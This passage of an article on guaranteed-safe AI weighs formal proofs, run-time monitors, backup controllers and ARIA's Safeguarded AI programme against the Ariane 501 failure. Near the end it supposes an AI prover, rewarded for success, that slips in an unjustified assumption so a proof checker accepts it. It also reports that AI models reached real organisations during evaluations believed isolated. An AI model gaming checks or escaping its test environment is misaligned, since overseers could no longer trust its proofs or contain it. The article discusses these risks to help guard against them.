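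Dickson also asks how buyers can know that a proof describes the machine they are getting. The manufacturer may have changed a circuit, and users of an online chatbot cannot see which system is answering. Inspections could help with physical machines, though he doubts that AI companies would accept them. On Ariane 501, the SRI matched its documents but not the rocket it flew on, so inspecting the unit alone would not have revealed the problem.

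### A monitor and something to fall back on

Because the world model may sometimes be wrong, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a monitor that checks for signs of inaccuracy and a trustworthy backup system that takes over if the monitor finds any. They note that just switching off the controller of a moving car would not be safe. In their example of an autonomous vehicle, the backup has a smaller safety specification and makes weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

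A monitor of this kind could have worked well on the SRI. Suppose the world model had included a limit of 6,550 on BH during alignment, the figure from the earlier simplified calculation for Ariane 4. If BH on flight 501 rose evenly from lift-off, it passed that limit after about 6 seconds, more than 20 seconds before the overflow. The software could then have stopped the alignment function and kept sending flight data. But somebody would have had to write down the figure and choose that response in advance.

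Ammann describes a version that needs a proof only for the next moment or two. An advanced controller, which may be a large AI system, runs the vehicle for as long as a simple baseline controller could still bring it to safety. The verifier has to check only that this remains true for at least two more steps. In the braking example, a car at 20 metres per second needs 35 metres to stop and covers 4 metres in two steps of a tenth of a second. The advanced controller may therefore keep control at a steady speed while the obstacle is at least 39 metres away. The model has to be right for a shorter period, but the verifier still needs the true current distance. If a camera overestimates that distance by 12 metres in fog, the guarantee fails unless a second kind of sensor checks the reading.

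A commenter under Ammann's post, evidently Hatfield-Dodds, called run-time monitoring an excellent idea that would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee!" The guarantee is conditional, and the monitor checks whether that condition holds, so monitoring still has a purpose, though the remark is a fair criticism of the name "guaranteed safe". He also called the proposal "vaporware" and said he would love to see a demonstration project.

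### Safeguarded AI changes course

The largest programme that might have provided such a demonstration is Safeguarded AI, which Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backs with £59 million. Dalrymple designed it and was its first director. According to Ammann's programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verifying "gatekeepers".

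ARIA has since changed much of this plan. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the programme because he had come to expect that general AI models would soon acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann, who has since succeeded him as director, writes that the £18 million set aside for that work went to tools for modelling and proof. She also thinks a timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

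ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page reports that the agency also dropped the planned second phase for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical processes, and moved its focus to cybersecurity. It let the existing first-phase projects run to their planned end. In one, researchers interviewed more than 80 professionals in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. A funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 sought some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them. The programme ends in late 2027.

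ARIA says it made the change because AI has advanced faster than it expected and secure software is urgently needed. The change also moves the programme towards problems where the requirements objection is weaker, because much of a program's surroundings consists of other programs and documented protocols. A verified program still depends on assumptions about hardware, compilers and attackers. Ammann cites a good precedent in HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which formally verified components withstood sustained attack by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. This is better evidence than a reconstruction after an accident because the testers did not start from a known fault.

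The drawback is that the programme will now produce less evidence on the harder question of whether anyone can build a trustworthy world model of a power grid or a road, though its first-phase projects may provide some. If the new teams succeed, they will show that AI can make verified software cheaper. Hatfield-Dodds also favours this, but he does not think it can replace other work on AI safety.

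### When proofs become cheap

Proof used to be the laborious part of formal verification. Dalrymple and colleagues wrote in 2024 that proving even simple properties of software needed highly specialised labour, and they hoped that AI would do much of it. A small program can check a finished proof, so nobody has to trust the AI system that found it. Checkers can fail too, as the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture showed, but engineers can examine a checker far more thoroughly than an AI model.

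AI theorem proving has progressed quickly. Ammann lists a paper that Hubert and colleagues published in *Nature* in November 2025 on olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning. She also lists DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI system from April 2025 that learned to split a theorem into smaller goals. Both concern mathematics, where problems are usually stated precisely, and neither measures how often an AI system can prove a property of flight software. The closest evidence from verification itself is indirect, such as the success of Vibecheck, the neural network verifier built with an AI coding assistant.

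Evidence on specifications is less encouraging. About one in five of the Vero collections had specification defects, and the true share is probably higher because the curators' check would have missed specifications that describe the wrong thing. Given the specification that confused decryption with encryption, even a perfect prover would have proved the wrong behaviour. These defects were in material prepared for testing provers, so they do not give an error rate for specifications that AI systems write. But a prover's success on a theorem is no evidence that the theorem expresses what people meant. In a March 2026 paper on Ammann's reading list, Lahiri calls the translation of intent into formal terms a "grand challenge".

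Dickson predicted this division in 2024. He accepted that AI would help with proving, but saw much less sign that it would help with modelling and specification, which he thought were the hardest parts. He also expected major AI support to come only with superintelligence, if at all. That now looks too pessimistic for proofs, but nobody has yet shown that he was wrong about world models.

The six conditions for prevention give a rough idea of what easier proof would change. With the invented probabilities of 0.2 for condition 4, a correct or open environment assumption, and 0.8 for each of the others, the probability that all six hold is 0.2 × 0.8⁵, or about 0.07. If easier proof made it certain that a usable method exists and that the team applies it to every component, the probability would rise to 0.2 × 0.8³, or about 0.10. As long as condition 4 stays at 0.2, improving the others cannot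 raise the result above 0.2.

Making proofs easier to produce can also help with condition 4, because a team that can run an analysis with almost no effort can leave every range open and have the analysis find the limits. An AI system could find these limits for every component, and again whenever the code changes.

The risk comes when the same AI system also chooses the assumptions. Dalrymple told ARIA that a trusted proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof must cover all cases. This is true for a fixed theorem, but an AI system told to prove that the conversion of BH cannot fail, and rewarded for success, could add the assumption that v never exceeds 30, and the checker would accept the result. The FreeRTOS engineers made a similar mistake without any reward for it. One remedy is to let the AI system propose assumptions but require somebody else to approve each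 one.

The number of assumptions then becomes the problem. Suppose a launcher's software has 2,000 components with ten assumptions each, and an engineer needs ten minutes to check one assumption. Checking all 20,000 would take about 3,300 hours, or roughly two years. Even with only three variables in question, the Ariane partners reached a wrong conclusion. But many of the assumptions would concern other programs, and a prover can check whether one program's guarantee implies another's assumption. If this settled 95% of the 20,000, an engineer could check the remaining 1,000 in about 170 hours, or one month.

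Ammann expects the same shift. As proof grows in scale, she writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and she wants tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Making proof easier therefore moves the difficulty to the assumptions, but it can also give reviewers a shorter and more precise list of them than the Ariane engineers had. A second AI system might help to review that list if it does not share the first system's blind spots. The second SRI on Ariane 501 had the same blind spots as the first.

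Such a list would still contain only assumptions that the analysis gives a reason to consider. For the SRI, it would have left out the assumption that the two units fail independently. Assumptions about where a system runs are just as easy to overlook. In 2026, AI models reached real organisations during evaluations that their developers wrongly believed were isolated.
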